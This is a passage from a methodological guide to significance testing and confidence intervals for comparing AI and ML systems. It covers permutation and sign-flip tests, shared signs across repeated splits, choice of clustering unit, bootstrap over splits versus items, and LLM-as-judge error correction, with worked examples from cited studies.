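A permutation test that uses random swaps cannot produce a p-value below 1/(repetitions + 1), which is 0.0001 for 9,999 repetitions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) therefore describes a reported value of 10⁻⁴ as the resolution of the test, not an estimate.

More repetitions lower that limit, but the number of nonzero differences imposes another. With d nonzero differences, a two-sided p-value cannot be smaller than 2/2^d. Five disagreements give a minimum of 0.0625, so even a 5–0 result is not significant at the 5% level. Six give a minimum of 0.031. A comparison of six models involves 15 pairs, and dividing the 5% level by 15 (the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests) lowers the threshold to 0.0033. A pair would then need at least ten disagreements, all in the same direction, which is a third of the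 items when there are only 30.

An item on which both systems get the same result stays in the evaluation set and in the denominator of the lead, but swapping its results doesn't change the lead. A swapped difference that ties with the original one counts as an exceedance. Such ties are common with right-or-wrong scores, and in the 12–7 split, counting only strictly larger differences would cut the p-value from 0.36 to 0.17. Rounding can cause the same error if a computer stores two equal leads as 0.05 and 0.0499999. Counting wins in whole numbers, or allowing a tiny tolerance, prevents this.

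A *one-sided* test counts only swaps that favor A by at least the original amount. It suits decisions where only one direction matters. In *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026), for example, the question is whether artificial training data improves a model, and data that makes no difference leads to the same choice as data that does harm. Most comparisons of two systems should use a two-sided test, because a lead for either system would matter. An evaluator who sees which system is ahead and then runs a one-sided test in its favor doubles the false positive rate. The 14–5 split would become "significant" that way, with a p-value of 0.032 instead of 0.064.

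When few differences are nonzero, a computer can go through every arrangement instead of sampling. Chandrahas's library does this for up to 12 items, and *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* does it for up to 20 tasks (about a million arrangements). For whole-number metrics built from sums over items, *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (2022) gives an algorithm that computes the exact p-value for much larger sets without listing the arrangements.

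### F1, AUC and other metrics that are not averages

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a system's positive decisions that are correct) and recall (the share of the positive items that it finds). It is computed over the whole set of items, so there are no per-item differences whose signs could be flipped. Instead, the evaluator swaps the two systems' decisions on a random subset of the items and recomputes both F1 scores.

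*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) runs this test on models that classify 900 Reddit comments by whether they spread or correct misinformation. The metric is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for three classes. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.42. The permutation test, with 10,000 rounds of swaps, gave a p-value below 0.001. Haiku led in all five folds, but a Wilcoxon test on the fold scores gave a p-value of 0.063, the lowest it can produce with five observations.

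The study replaces p-values of zero with 1 divided by the number of permutations, instead of adding 1 to the numerator and denominator. With 10,000 permutations, this makes no practical difference. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.0001, or 0.002 after multiplying by 17 to correct for the 17 comparisons and rounding. Six of the comparisons have this corrected value. The test suits the ready-made models better than the two that the team retrained for each fold, because item-by-item swaps don't account for the training run that all items in a fold share.

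For such metrics, the difference between testing exchangeability and testing equal performance can matter even in large samples. A detector with high precision and another with high recall can have the same F1 even though their decisions are not exchangeable. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) warns that permutation tests are exact for testing equal distributions but generally not valid for testing equal parameters, however large the sample. A small p-value is evidence that the two systems behave differently, but weaker evidence that their F1 scores differ. The paper proposes computing a large-sample p-value for equal parameters on every swapped dataset and comparing those values instead of the raw differences.

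AUC depends on how a system's scores rank the items, so the evaluator must swap scores rather than decisions. *ProMMF_Kron*, a study on predicting which stomach cancer patients respond to immunotherapy, compares models by swapping each observation's two scores with probability one half and repeating this 5,000 times. Swapping scores is safe only if they are comparable between the two systems.

Suppose A and B rank 50 positive and 50 negative items identically, each with an AUC of 0.90, but A's scores run from 0 to 1 and B's from 10 to 100. After the swaps, each list mixes scores from both, and every score from B outranks every score from A, regardless of the item. The AUC of each mixed list drops to about 0.70 on average. The difference in AUC between the lists depends on how many positive and negative items happened to receive B's larger scores, and has a standard deviation of about 0.10.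 A real difference would have to reach about 0.20 to be significant, so the test would miss most differences worth finding.

Converting each system's scores to ranks within the evaluation set removes the mismatch and leaves both AUCs unchanged. *A statistical framework to evaluate virtual screening* permutes these ranks to compare methods that search for active drug compounds. *Systematic Evaluation of Candidate Blood Markers for Detecting Ovarian Cancer* instead standardises every marker to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 among healthy women, which also preserves each marker's AUC. Neither step guarantees exchangeability, because two sets of scores can still have differently shaped distributions among the positive items, and ranks depend on the other items in the set.

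The evaluator can also avoid swapping scores. The *pROC* package resamples items with replacement, keeps each item's two scores together, and divides the observed difference in AUC by its standard deviation across the resamples. A's scores never enter B's list, so the two systems' scores can be on different scales. When a system will make decisions with a threshold from the calibration set, it is simpler still to swap those decisions and compare accuracy or F1, which is also closer to how people will use the system.

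### Several answers or decisions per item

An evaluator may collect 50 answers to each of eight questions to allow for randomness in a language model's answers, which gives 400 answers but only eight items. The simplest sound method is to average each system's scores within each item, subtract one system's average from the other's, and flip the signs of the eight differences. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is then 2/2⁸ ≈ 0.008, however many answers the systems generate.

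Nadaf follows this principle in experiments on fine-tuned models that give harmful answers, using the prompt as the unit of inference, with up to 50 answers per prompt. Chandrahas likewise treats repeated answers to a question as one cluster, and cites earlier work in which correct standard errors were more than three times as large as naive ones.

Averaging takes care of both kinds of randomness at once. Let ω² be the variance of the true difference from item to item, and s² the variance that generation adds to the difference when each system answers once. With k answers per item from each system and n items, the variance of the average lead is

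(ω² + s²/k)/n.

More answers per item shrink only the second term, while more items shrink both. The sign-flip test does not need separate estimates of the two variances, because the item averages already reflect both. Estimating them separately does show whether adding answers or items would help more. Both systems should have the same number of answers per item, because an average of four answers is noisier than an average of 50, so the two are not exchangeable.

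Pooling the answers to an item and dealing them out again at random between A and B tests a stronger null hypothesis, that both systems draw their answers to every item from the same distribution. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, define their null hypothesis this way and mix the two systems' responses to simulate it. In simulations with 1,000 items and five responses per item, they compare six ways of resampling items and responses, and find that variation among responses has a large effect on p-values. Their null hypothesis is suitable when any difference in behavior matters. But if A is better on some items and B on others, shuffling answers within items leaves that variation out of the null distribution, and with many answers per item, a lead that comes from the choice of items can look significant.

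One answer can also produce several decisions. In Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* (2026), a language model marks students' chemistry answers against several criteria each. Showing the model five worked examples corrected 54 of its 819 decisions and made 32 correct ones wrong. A McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.02, but Rao and Callison-Burch decline to run it because decisions about one student's answer are not independent. Swapping all the decisions about an answer together would account for this dependence. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) describes the corresponding choice for summaries, between swapping individual scores and swapping all scores for a document. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which evaluates a Yiddish language model, applies the exact test to individual words, although words from the same sentence are hardly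 independent.

Items can also be dependent because the same people rated them. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons using safety ratings from 123 people who all rated the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept the same raters across conversations. If a rater's habits affect every item, averaging the ratings within each item does not remove that effect.

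The test also does not account for the choice of judge. Rao and Callison-Burch used a paired permutation test to compare two AI research assistants on 65 questions. The p-value was 0.003 when one language model judged the reports and 0.219 when another did. Both results can be correct, because each describes how the assistants would compare on new questions with one particular judge.

### What one evaluation set leaves out

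The test uses only the items in one evaluation set, which wastes half the pool for fixed systems like A and B. A lead of 0.05 has a p-value of 0.36 on the typical half and 0.14 on all 200 items. Systems that need calibration cannot be tested on the items used to calibrate them, but another split would put those items in the evaluation set.

Repeating the calibration or training on the same split does not make up for this. In a simulation by Eve and colleagues, refitting a model with random features 20 times on one split reduced the noise as much as making the evaluation set 2.3 times as large. Using a new split for each refit reduced it as much as making the set 9.3 times as large. Ridge regression gives the same result every time it is refit on the same split, so repetition there did not reduce the noise.

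The result also depends on which half the evaluator tests on. The lucky split puts 9 of A's wins and 10 of B's in its calibration set. If the evaluator had tested on that half instead, B would have led by one item, with a p-value of 1. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) describes the same problem for researchers who split a shared dataset differently and disagree about significance.

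Running the test on all 20 splits yields 20 p-values. Each is valid alone, but they are dependent because the evaluation sets overlap, so combining them requires a method that accounts for the dependence. Choosing one p-value after seeing the results changes the error rate. For fixed systems, it is simpler to make the swaps once per item and apply them to every split containing that item, which produces a single p-value.

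## One item-level test across all splits

Swapping once per item replaces the 20 dependent p-values with a single test:

1. Draw the splits, calibrate in each one, and record every evaluation item's paired difference.
2. Average the paired differences within each split, then average the R split scores. This is the observed lead.
3. Toss one coin per item. On heads, reverse the sign of that item's paired difference in every split that evaluated it.
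4. Recompute the average over splits.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for example 9,999 times, and compute the p-value from the exceedances, as for a single split.

In the running example, item 1 counts as +1 in 11 of the 20 splits. If its coin lands heads, it counts as −1 in all 11. For a metric such as F1, the evaluator swaps the two systems' decisions on item 1 in all 11 splits and recomputes F1 in each.

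For averages, the computer does not have to go through the splits again on every repetition. Let n_r be the number of evaluation items in split r, and d_ir the paired difference of item i in that split. Item i then contributes

u_i = (1/R) × Σ d_ir/n_r

to the observed lead, where the sum runs over the splits that evaluated it. The observed lead is the sum of all the u_i, and each repetition only flips their signs. With 20 splits of 100 evaluation items, each appearance is worth 1/2,000. Item 1 contributes 11/2,000 = 0.0055, and item 2, which B wins in nine splits, contributes −0.0045. If calibration changes a system from split to split, an item might count as +1 in six splits, 0 in four and −1 in one, for a contribution of 5/2,000.

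The 162 tied items contribute nothing. Flipping the signs of the other 38 produces leads with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √Σu_i², or about 0.032. A's lead of 0.05 is 1.58 standard deviations from zero, so the p-value is about 0.11. The t-test across the same 20 splits gave a t of 7.3.

### The error of drawing new signs in each split

An evaluator can easily run this test incorrectly by stacking the 2,000 paired differences in one table and passing them to a standard permutation function. The function tosses a separate coin for every row, so item 1 gets 11 tosses. About half of them land heads, and the item's contribution nearly cancels. The same happens to every other item, so the swapped leads center on zero with a standard deviation of only 0.0097. None of 9,999 repetitions is likely to reach 0.05, and the function returns its smallest possible p-value, 0.0001.

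| Test on the 20 half-splits | Standard deviation without a real difference | p-value | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test across splits | 0.0069 | below 0.000001 | 65% |
| New signs in every split | 0.0097 | 0.0000003 (reported as 0.0001) | 55% |
| One sign per item, splits weighted equally | 0.0316 | 0.11 | 5% |
| One sign per item, items weighted equally | 0.0308 | 0.14 | 3% |

With 100 splits instead of 20, drawing new signs in every split raises the false positive rate to 78%.

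Pooling the evaluation sets and testing the rows as separate items makes the same mistake. *Regimes* (2026), which tests an automated loop for improving an AI system, includes a pooled summary of about 500 held-out questions from five splits. The splits all draw on the same 500 questions, so five random sets of 100 would contain only about 336 different ones. For fixed systems, counting the repeats as new questions raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%. *Regimes* acknowledges the overlap and calls its significance tests exploratory. It relies mainly on the splits agreeing in direction, but splits tend to agree when they share questions.

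### Equal weight per split or per item

The procedure gives every split the same weight, so an item in 14 evaluation sets counts twice as much as an item in only 7. The alternative is to average each item's paired differences over the splits where it was evaluated, and then average over items. The sign flips work the same way with either weighting.

Unequal counts reduce precision somewhat. The variance formula for repeated splits, which a theorem in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* extends to refitted systems in large pools, shows how much. With 20 splits that each evaluate half the pool, the variance is 1.05 times as large as when every item counts equally, a negligible increase. With five splits that each evaluate a fifth of the pool, the factor is 1.8, and about a third of the items are never evaluated. Weighting the remaining items equally reduces the factor to about 1.5,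 but including the missing items requires more splits or a systematic rotation.

For fixed systems, equal weight per item is also better because the result doesn't depend on the random splits. As long as every item appears at least once, the test is the exact McNemar test on all 200 items, with a p-value of 0.14. With equal weight per split, the average lead moves by about 0.007 from one set of 20 splits to the next, so two evaluators with the same data could easily report p-values of 0.07 and 0.17.

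Most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.14 comes from ties. When all items have the same weight, many of the swapped leads equal 0.05 exactly, and every tie counts as an exceedance. Unequal weights break most of these ties. The mid-p version of the McNemar test, which counts each tie as half an exceedance, also gives 0.11.

The case for weighting splits equally is stronger when the evaluator refits the systems for each split. An item that appears in three splits then has a noisier average than one that appears in 12, and weighting splits equally gives it less influence. The published result is also usually the mean over splits, and the p-value should apply to that result. Either weighting is defensible if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the p-values.

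### What calibration does to validity

The shared-sign test is exact for fixed systems. Once the evaluator has drawn the splits, the number of times each item counts is constant. If A's and B's results are exchangeable, every combination of signs is equally likely, whatever those constants are. This requires that the splits not depend on which system won which item. The evaluator can still balance the splits by the correct answers, because swapping two systems' results doesn't change those answers.

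This argument fails with calibration. Suppose we use each split's calibration set to choose a threshold above which software accepts a system's answers, and A gives a very high score to a wrong answer on item 7. When item 7 is in the calibration set, it raises A's threshold and changes A's results on other items. Those items' paired differences then depend on item 7 and therefore on each other, but the test flips each sign separately, as if the differences were independent.

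In large pools this often matters little. The central limit theorem in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* covers models of any complexity, refitted in every split, provided only that the refitted model converges to some limit as the data grow, however slowly. The average over splits then varies around its target like an average of independent item scores, so the standard error should be based on the items. The target is the average performance of the models that these particular splits produced, which is narrower than the performance of a learning algorithm on fresh training sets.

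The theorem does not help when two systems converge to the same predictions, as they might if A and B are one model with thresholds chosen by two similar rules. They then disagree only on a few borderline items, and random variation in the calibration sets largely determines which system does better on them. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* warns that ordinary confidence intervals can be too narrow in this case. It proposes a test for comparing a refitted model with a simple baseline. The test keeps a separate difference for each split, estimates how these differences vary together because the splits share items, and simulates from that estimate to find the critical value. An evaluator can suspect the problem when two systems disagree on very few items and the better system on those items changes from split to split.

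### Swapping before calibration

A stricter test swaps the systems' outputs at the start of the analysis. The evaluator runs both systems on all 200 items and stores their raw outputs, such as confidence scores. For each item, the evaluator then swaps A's and B's outputs with probability one half, and the swap holds in every calibration and evaluation set that contains the item. The evaluator chooses the thresholds again in all 20 splits, scores the results and averages the scores, then repeats the process thousands of times with new random swaps.

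This test is exact despite the calibration, because every repetition now recomputes the influence of item 7 on other items. To choose among prompts, the evaluator stores each system's answers under every candidate prompt and swaps an item's full set of answers.

The null hypothesis is correspondingly stronger because it requires the raw outputs to be exchangeable, not just the final results. If two systems are equally accurate after calibration but have different score distributions, the test may reject more than 5% of the time. As with AUC, the scores also need a common scale before the swap, because thresholds chosen on a mixture of both systems' scores are otherwise meaningless.

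The computing time depends on what the calibration involves. Two systems, 20 splits and 9,999 repetitions require about 400,000 calibrations. If each calibration only chooses a threshold from stored scores and takes a millisecond, the test takes seven minutes. If each one trains a model for a minute, the test takes nine months, or five and a half days with only 199 repetitions. Training also rules out comparing two different learning algorithms this way, because they have no outputs to swap item by item until after training. The method still works if A and B are the same algorithm applied to two versions of every item, for example with and without an extra measurement.

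Alve (2026) states in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* that a permutation test keeps its error rate if the analyst reruns the complete analysis, including tuning and model selection, in the same way on every permuted dataset. Unlike the comparison of A and B, Alve's application shuffles people's outcomes to test whether a single prediction method beats chance. Folds balanced by outcome must be redrawn for each shuffle, but the splits can stay the same when the analyst swaps two systems' outputs.

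In simulations with 40 people and no real effect, Alve selected the best of eight prediction methods. The test was significant 24% of the time when the permutations refitted only the winning method, and 4% of the time when they repeated the selection. Each rate comes from only 25 to 30 simulated studies, but the difference clearly arises because selecting the best method makes prediction look better even when there is no effect. Repeating the selection on shuffled outcomes raised the average AUC from 0.479 to 0.557.

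*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) also recommends permuting the whole procedure, but expects only negligible differences in large samples. It considers a single classifier, trained on one half of the data and evaluated on the other, rather than the best of several. The shared-sign test is probably good enough for an evaluator who sets a single threshold per split, but the stricter version is worth the computation for one who selects among many prompts or models. Alve points out that the stricter version cannot correct for choices a team made while designing the analysis.

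### A study of facial expressions

*Faces or Models?* (Wang, November 2026) shows how the shared-sign idea performs with refitted systems. Wang tested five open-source models that recognise facial expressions on 2,052 photographs of 171 adults, 12 per person. All five were less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points.

Wang asked whether the models fail to extract the relevant features of older faces, or extract them but interpret them incorrectly. To find out, Wang froze each network and trained a new final layer on its features, using photographs of 36 young people, 36 older people, or 18 of each. Wang tested all three versions on the same held-out people and repeated the experiment over 20 random splits.

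The database contains 57 older adults. Each split uses 36 for training and 21 for evaluation, so each older adult is held out in about seven of the 20 splits. Wang averaged each person's accuracy over those splits and ran the permutation test on the person-level averages. This is the shared-sign test with equal weight per person.

To check this choice, Wang simulated datasets with no true effect. A Wilcoxon test across the splits gave a false positive in 25% of them, and the person-level test did so in 3%. The formula for a t-test across 20 splits gives a false positive rate of 56% for fixed systems evaluated on 21 of 57 people. If the simulation used the same proportions, a rate of 25% corresponds to a correlation between splits of about 0.1, instead of the 0.37 for fixed systems. This fits the low correlations that Nadeau and Bengio measured for retrained models.

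The 3% is the more useful number because the person-level test is only approximate when each split trains a new classifier. The approximation held here, but conditions were favourable because the classifier was a simple linear one on frozen features and every split drew a new group of people to train it.

For all five models, the final layer trained on older faces was 6.1 to 13.7 points better at reading older people than the one trained on young faces (p = 0.0002 for each model after correction for multiple tests). The features were evidently adequate, and the problem was in the final layer. Effects this large would have been significant with almost any test.

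Wang also trained a classifier only on the positions of points on the face. Training it on young people instead of older ones reduced its accuracy on older people by 2.9 points, a borderline result with a person-level p-value of 0.05. A test across the 20 splits could easily have made this result look conclusive.

### Choosing the unit when items come in groups

The unit should be whatever the evaluator would need a new sample of to repeat the study, which here is people, so all 12 photographs of a person share one coin toss. Using the photograph as the unit would have turned Wang's 57 older people into 684 items, but a person whose neutral face looks sad to a model will probably look sad in both neutral photographs.

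Zhu and Sabuncu (2018), in *A Probabilistic Disease Progression Model for Predicting Future Clinical Outcome*, used this rule in a study of Alzheimer's disease with 3,057 people and 9,716 time points. They compared their model with six simpler methods by swapping the prediction models' labels 10,000 times. Each time, they made one swap decision per person and applied it to all of that person's visits.

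Using too small a unit can be as damaging as testing across splits. Alve simulated studies of 20, 40 and 80 people, each with 8 to 30 overlapping stretches of sensor data. Although there was no real effect, a test that treated every stretch as independent was significant in 70%, 77% and 80% of the studies, respectively. Adding people did not help, because the test also treated their stretches as independent.

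Questions about the same document cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose the 200 items in the running example are ten questions about each of 20 documents, and the paired differences for two questions about the same document have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the lead is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as for independent questions. A's lead of 0.05 falls from about 1.6 standard errors to 0.9, and the p-value rises to 0.34. A test with one sign per question would have a false positive rate of about 24%. A test with one sign per document accounts for the correlation without having to estimate it.

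If the systems are refit on each split, all items from the same group should also stay on the same side of the split. A model trained on six of a person's twelve photographs has an advantage on the other six. *Model validation in machine learning* advises checking how many cases of each class and group will be in the evaluation set at a given percentage. With 20 documents, a 20% evaluation set contains only four.

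A whole dataset is the largest possible unit, and the right one for claims about new tasks. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured how much five mistakes in data handling inflate AUC. Eight datasets, five mistakes, three kinds of model and five splits made 600 paired comparisons. Sharma averaged over the models and splits, leaving one value per dataset for each mistake. The worst mistake was replacing categories with their average outcome before splitting, which lets information about the evaluation labels into training. It inflated AUC in all eight datasets, by 2.42 points on average. The corrected p-value of 0.0195 is the smallest that a one-sided test on eight values can give after correction for five tests. Six of the datasets are standard public ones and two are synthetic, so Sharma calls the tests descriptive evidence about this collection, not a guarantee for tabular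 data in general.

The choice of unit can change whether a result is significant. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) compared two penalty settings in a score used to choose which version of a model to keep during training. The experiment had nine combinations of dataset and difficulty level, each with five training runs and two selection methods. Treating all 90 pairs as independent gave a p-value of 0.017 for both scoring rules. The main analysis averaged the pairs within each combination and left out one combination that Ahmadian had added later. The p-values on the remaining eight averages were 0.50 and 0.125.

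The p-value of 0.017 is wrong because the two selection methods use the same training run. But the larger p-values are weak evidence that the penalties perform equally well. Five of the eight differences were exactly zero for one scoring rule and three for the other, so the smallest p-values the test could have produced were 0.25 and 0.0625, neither of which is significant. Ahmadian notes that the eight combinations come from only two datasets and describes the experiment as a case study. A claim about new datasets would therefore rest on a sample of two, which is too small for any test to be very useful.

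### Cross-validation that evaluates each item once

In k-fold cross-validation, every item is tested equally often, so unequal counts don't reduce precision. The two weightings are the same if the folds are equal in size. If the evaluator repeats the cross-validation ten times, each item has ten paired differences, and a single coin flip determines whether the signs of all ten are reversed.

*Long Live Fine-Tuning*, the study of 900 Reddit comments about misinformation, uses five folds that each hold out 180 comments. It joins the five sets of predictions into one list of 900 per model and runs its permutation test on the full list. RoBERTa, a small model trained each time on the other four folds, scored 0.123 higher than Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the ready-made models (corrected p = 0.002). RoBERTa's lead of 0.030 over DistilBERT, another small trained model, was not significant even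 before correction (p = 0.107).

Because F1 is not an average over items, the F1 of the pooled list differs from the mean of the five fold scores. The difference is usually small, but it can change the sign of a close result. In one case, a model's new labels for comments about immigration scored 0.002 higher than its old labels on the pooled list but 0.006 lower when averaged over folds. The swaps work with either statistic, as long as the evaluator chooses one in advance. Pooling is riskier for AUC because it compares scores across folds, and each fold's scores come from a different trained model. Alve therefore repeated an AUC analysis with ranks in place of scores, and the conclusion held.

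The study's unit is the comment, but these come from 62 discussion threads about three false claims. Replies in the same thread may share phrases and jokes that one model handles better than another, and a test that swaps the two models' predictions for whole threads at a time would allow for that. RoBERTa's lead over Haiku was 0.157 for the claim about the environment, 0.149 for the one about health and 0.070 for the one about immigration, where it was not significant. The small p-value for all 900 comments therefore supports a prediction about further comments on these three claims. For a prediction about a fourth claim, the units are the three claims, and a two-sided sign-flip test on three values cannot give a p-value below 0.25.

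## Confidence intervals from resampling splits and from resampling items

A confidence interval shows how large A's lead could plausibly be, which a p-value of 0.14 does not. The bootstrap is a convenient way to compute the interval because it needs no formula for the standard error. An evaluator with 20 splits can resample either the 20 split scores or the 200 items. In the running example, resampling the splits gives an interval from about 0.037 to 0.063, which makes A look certainly better. Resampling the items gives an interval from about −0.01 to 0.11, which includes zero.

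### The two algorithms

The *bootstrap over splits* uses the split scores as its data:

1. Draw R scores at random, with replacement, from the R split scores.
2. Average them.
3. Repeat both steps many times, for example 10,000, and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages.

The *item bootstrap* uses the items as its data:

1. Draw N items at random, with replacement, from the pool. Keep A's and B's results on each item together.
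2. Run the whole analysis on the resampled pool: make R splits, calibrate in each one if the systems need it, score both systems and average the R differences.
3. Repeat both steps many times and report the same percentiles.

As André, Heitz and colleagues explain in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a confidence interval measures how much a result would change on different test sets from the same population. The item bootstrap simulates these test sets. One resampled pool may contain 30 wins for A and 10 for B, and another 18 and 17. The bootstrap over splits keeps the pool fixed, so every resample is drawn from results on the same 24 wins for A and 14 for B.

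The width of the split interval depends on the standard error across splits, which is 0.031/√20 = 0.007 for 20 splits. The interval runs from 0.044 to 0.056 with 100 splits and from 0.048 to 0.052 with 1,000. As splits are added, it narrows around the full-pool lead of 0.05, which the evaluator could have calculated without any splits. It is far too narrow as an interval for A's lead on new items. With 20 half-splits, such intervals contain the true lead only about a third of the time instead of 95%.

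For fixed systems, the item bootstrap amounts to resampling the 200 paired differences and averaging each resample. These averages have a standard deviation of about 0.031, which extra splits hardly change. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many items.

### When to resample splits

The bootstrap over splits is suited to estimating how much a result depends on the random division. If two people with the same items use different random seeds, their averages of 20 half-splits typically differ by about 0.01, and the bootstrap over splits estimates this variation well. It also suits a study whose items are the entire population of interest, such as all the patients a clinic treated last year. In such a study, if the systems need calibrating, the division is one of the few remaining sources of uncertainty.

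A confidence interval from resampling splits misleads readers who take it as a prediction for new items, which is how most people read a confidence interval in an evaluation. A simple check is to ask whether running another 10,000 splits would shrink the interval almost to a point. If so, it does not describe new items.

### Three meanings of "±"

Papers often report an average over splits followed by "±" and a number, without saying what the number is. In the running example, it could be the *standard deviation across splits* (0.031), which describes how far a single split's score tends to fall from the average, or the *standard error across splits* (0.007), which describes the precision of the average over this pool's splits. Some papers instead give a *percentile range of the split scores*, such as the middle 95%, which here runs from about −0.01 to 0.11. This range is unstable with only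 20 splits because the most extreme one or two scores determine its ends.

More splits shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation or the percentile range. Whether the standard deviation is correct depends on how the evaluator divides the pool, although it looks safer because it does not shrink.

Let S be the standard deviation of the paired differences in the pool. Scoring two fixed systems on all N items gives a standard error of S/√N. A split's score is the average of n items drawn without replacement, so with the pool held fixed its variance is

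(S²/n) × (1 − n/N) = (S²/N) × (N − n)/n.

The factor 1 − n/N is there because the draws use up a finite pool. If n equalled N, every split would give the same score. Taking the square root gives

standard deviation across splits = full-pool standard error × √(calibration size/evaluation size).

The two are equal only for half-splits. The table applies the formula to the 200 items of the running example, with A's lead fixed at 0.05.

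| Items evaluated per split | Standard deviation across splits | Standard error across 20 splits | Middle 95% of split scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.061 | 0.014 | −0.07 to 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.007 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| 160 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.02 to 0.08 |

The full-pool standard error is 0.031 in every row. Someone who evaluates on 160 items per split and reads the percentile range as a confidence interval would conclude that A is better. With 40 items per split, the interval would be twice as wide as it should be. The half-split range matches the item bootstrap only because the calibration and evaluation sets are the same size.

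### A conformal-prediction study with 20 splits

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. Calibration data determine how large the sets must be to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The *coverage* is the share of sets that contain it.

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply this to debates among three language models. The models discuss a multiple-choice question for four rounds, and each gives a probability for every option. The set contains every option whose average probability reaches the calibrated threshold. The system answers if one option remains and passes the question to a person if several remain.

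The main results come from one half-and-half split per subject. To see how much the choice of split mattered, the team repeated the split 20 times in eight subjects. Final-round coverage was 95.2 ± 1.6% for engineering (969 questions) and 95.0 ± 1.0% for law (1,101 questions). The study defines "±" as the standard deviation across splits.

The formula for fixed systems predicts a standard deviation of only 0.7 points for engineering because it leaves out the threshold. When a split puts more hard questions in the test half, the calibration half has fewer of them, so the threshold is too strict when the test questions need larger sets. The two effects are equally large and change coverage in the same direction, which doubles the standard deviation to 1.4 points. Across the eight subjects, this reasoning predicts an average of 1.37 points, compared with a published average of 1.31.

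For the same reason, average coverage is uninformative about the models. Randomly splitting any pool of questions makes the calibration and test halves interchangeable, so conformal prediction reaches its target coverage on average over all splits. An average near 95% confirms that the procedure works as intended, but it would be the same with much harder questions or much weaker models.

The standard error across splits correctly measures the uncertainty of this average, which is unusual. If the whole pool has too many hard questions, this affects both halves and cancels out, so the coverage figures from different splits are almost uncorrelated even though the splits share questions.

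The standard deviation instead measures how far coverage could miss its target if a company calibrated once. About half of the variance comes from chance variation in the threshold, which persists after deployment. The rest is measurement noise from the finite test half. The true coverage of a single deployed threshold would therefore have a standard deviation of about 1.0 point.

The study gives no "±" for its most striking result. In law, the system was right on 90.0% of the questions it settled by itself before the last round, compared with 67.9% for a rule that stops as soon as the models agree. The published rates imply that the 90.0% comes from about 30 questions in one split, 27 of them answered correctly. A standard 95% interval for 27 out of 30 runs from 74% to 97%, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the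 system declining uncertain questions, not to better reasoning. The team could have used the 20 extra splits to measure how much the 90.0% varies, but used them only for coverage.

### The item bootstrap when systems need calibrating

Step 2 of the item bootstrap needs more care when the calibration set affects the systems. A resampled pool of 200 contains only about 127 distinct items, because many are drawn more than once. If the evaluator divides the 200 draws at random, about 39% of the evaluation draws also have a copy in the calibration set. A classifier may have memorised the answers to those items, and would then score better on them than on new items. The evaluator should therefore divide the distinct items first and put all copies of an item on the same side. If the items come in groups, the evaluator should resample whole groups.

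Each resample should also use as many splits as the original analysis. In the running example, using a single split per resample would give a standard deviation of 0.053 instead of 0.032, because the results would vary with the choice of that split as well as with the items sampled.

Like swapping before calibration, this is affordable for setting thresholds but often not for training models.

Copies also reduce the number of different items in a calibration set to about 63 in about 100 draws, so a trained model tends to be weaker in the resamples than in the original analysis. If this hurts A more than B, the resampled leads will centre below the original lead. A reasonable remedy is to report the original lead plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the resampled leads, instead of their percentiles.

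It would be much cheaper to calibrate once and resample only the evaluation items, but the interval would then leave out the luck of the calibration set. Recent work on language models as judges shows how much this can matter. A judge model marks answers as right or wrong and makes mistakes, so researchers have people label a calibration set, measure the judge's error rates on it and correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the correction

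θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where p is the share of answers that the judge marks as right, q₁ is the share of right answers that it accepts and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The variance of the corrected accuracy θ is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Here n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the calibration set. Only the first term in the brackets shrinks when the evaluator adds test answers.

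Lee and colleagues use as an illustration a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If it marks 700 of 1,000 test answers as right, the corrected accuracy is 66.7%. Resampling only the test answers gives an interval of about ±4.7 percentage points, but with a calibration set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the full formula gives ±9.5. Even with unlimited test answers, the interval would still be ±8.2 points.

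Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, resamples the calibration items and the test items separately. When comparing two models, Fiedler draws the same test questions for both. Separate resampling fits a design in which each item is always used for calibration or always used for testing. With repeated random splits, an item can be a calibration item in one split and a test item in the next, so the evaluator should resample the whole pool and then split it.

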